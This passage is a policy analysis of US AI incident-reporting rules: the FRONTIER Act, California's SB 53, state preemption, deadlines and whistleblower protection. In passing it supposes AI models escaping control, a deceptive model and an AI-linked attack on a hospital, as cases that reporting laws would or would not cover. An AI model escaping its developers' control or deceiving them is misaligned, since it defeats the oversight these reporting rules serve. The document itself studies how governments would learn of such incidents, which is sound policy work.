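The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would replace state reporting with a federal reporting requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a 269-page draft in June. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required large developers to report incidents to both federal and state regulators within 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They then split the draft into 11 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers frontier models. It sets a shorter deadline than the draft and requires reports only to a federal office.

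Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill uses SB 53's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement that weight theft or loss of control result in injury, so version A would be reportable.

| | SB 53 today | November recommendations | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
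| Harmless escape | Usually not reportable | Reportable in at least some cases | Reportable as loss of control or weight theft |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 48 hours | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Contents | Four items | No new items announced | Similar items, plus any the Under Secretary adds by regulation |
| Who gets the report | Cal OES | State government | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in |
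| Who can face a penalty for not reporting | Large developers | No change announced | All frontier developers |
| Official duty to tell the FBI or CISA | None | None announced | None in the reporting section |

As the last row shows, federal reporting alone would not ensure that reports reach federal responders. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the bill's reporting section does not direct anyone to forward reports to investigators. Once in force, CIRCIA's 24-hour rule for federal agencies would send reports of cyberattacks to CISA. But a report of a deceptive model that had attacked nothing could still go no further than the Commerce Department.

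The bill does require a developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, without the ambiguous phrase that weakens California's version. Auditors of the very largest developers would also have 72 hours to refer to the Secretary of Commerce any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could suspend its use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

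States would no longer be the first to receive incident reports. Their attorneys general could ask for the federal reports, but the bill doesn't give emergency agencies that option, so Cal OES would depend on California's Attorney General for a copy.

### What "new" state duties means

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the section targets. But a court could read "new" to mean duties that a state adds after Congress acts. Under that reading, SB 53 would survive in its present narrow form, but California could not adopt the wider trigger or the 48-hour deadline. Utah could not add a reporting requirement either. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative there, plans to reintroduce a bill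 that would require AI companies to report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Shutdown orders are not on section 9's list, so California might keep a power to shut down dangerous models but lose the reports it would need to decide when to use it. A developer would probably argue that a state order conflicted with the federal one.

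Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor, which would set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. She published a summary of this version on 19 November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

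A federal floor might not preserve the current SB 53, because its 15-day deadline and injury conditions are weaker than the July bill's terms. It would probably preserve a version with a 48-hour deadline. A state law could also be stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and Trahan's published outline does not appear to specify who would decide whether such a law meets the floor. If the rewritten bill passes, California's choices in early 2027 may therefore determine whether it keeps its own reporting system.

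The industry's case for a single rule has some merit for incident reports. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that differing state definitions create uncertainty and weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. The concern about uncertainty applies to incident reports, and one federal report would spare analysts from matching filings in three states. The concern about smaller businesses hardly applies, since the laws cover only companies that train frontier models. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this has little bearing on incident reporting because most of the sum is tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI.

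### Where the federal measures stand

| Measure | Effect on state reporting laws | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | In force; repeals nothing by itself |
| FTC policy statement | Would treat conflicting state laws as preempted | Still a proposal in late November |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bars new state duties on incident reporting | In committee since 23 July |
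| Trahan's rewrite | Keeps state laws that protect more than the bill does | Summary only |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Overrides state law only where the two conflict | Draft since March |

Two narrower bills have also stayed in committee: the AI Kill Switch Act and a House bill with one Republican sponsor, tracked in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

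Democrats will then control both chambers. Several want mandatory incident disclosure, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be in the House. A federal reporting duty looks more likely in 2027 than it did in 2026, and broad preemption without one looks less likely. Trump could still veto a bill he thought would slow the industry.

### If state laws go and nothing replaces them

Congress has twice considered overriding state AI laws without creating a general incident-reporting duty to replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

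If SB 53 and its two successors had been displaced in that way, the developer in version B would not have to report the AI incident to any government. Without the 24-hour rule, the developer would also not have to call the police while other patients were in danger. The hospital could still report an unexplained intrusion, and CIRCIA might eventually require it to. Federal investigators would then know the victim's identity but not the culprit's, as may have been the case for the police for a week in July.

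The immediate loss would be small, because no developer is publicly known to have filed under SB 53 and the law probably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The loss would grow from January 2027, when New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines begin, and again if California required reports of more kinds of incidents.

The same gap could arise temporarily under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting system, and the July bill could end the state duties before then. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. A clause keeping each state duty in force until the federal system opened would be enough to prevent this gap.

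Reports from employees would partly replace the missing reports, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to protect employees who make them. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the June draft protected whistleblowers and the July bill does not, even though any member of the public could use the bill's reporting system. California's protection for safety staff who warn a federal authority of a catastrophic danger might survive, since it isn't a reporting duty on developers. Employees in states without such a law would risk their jobs by reporting.
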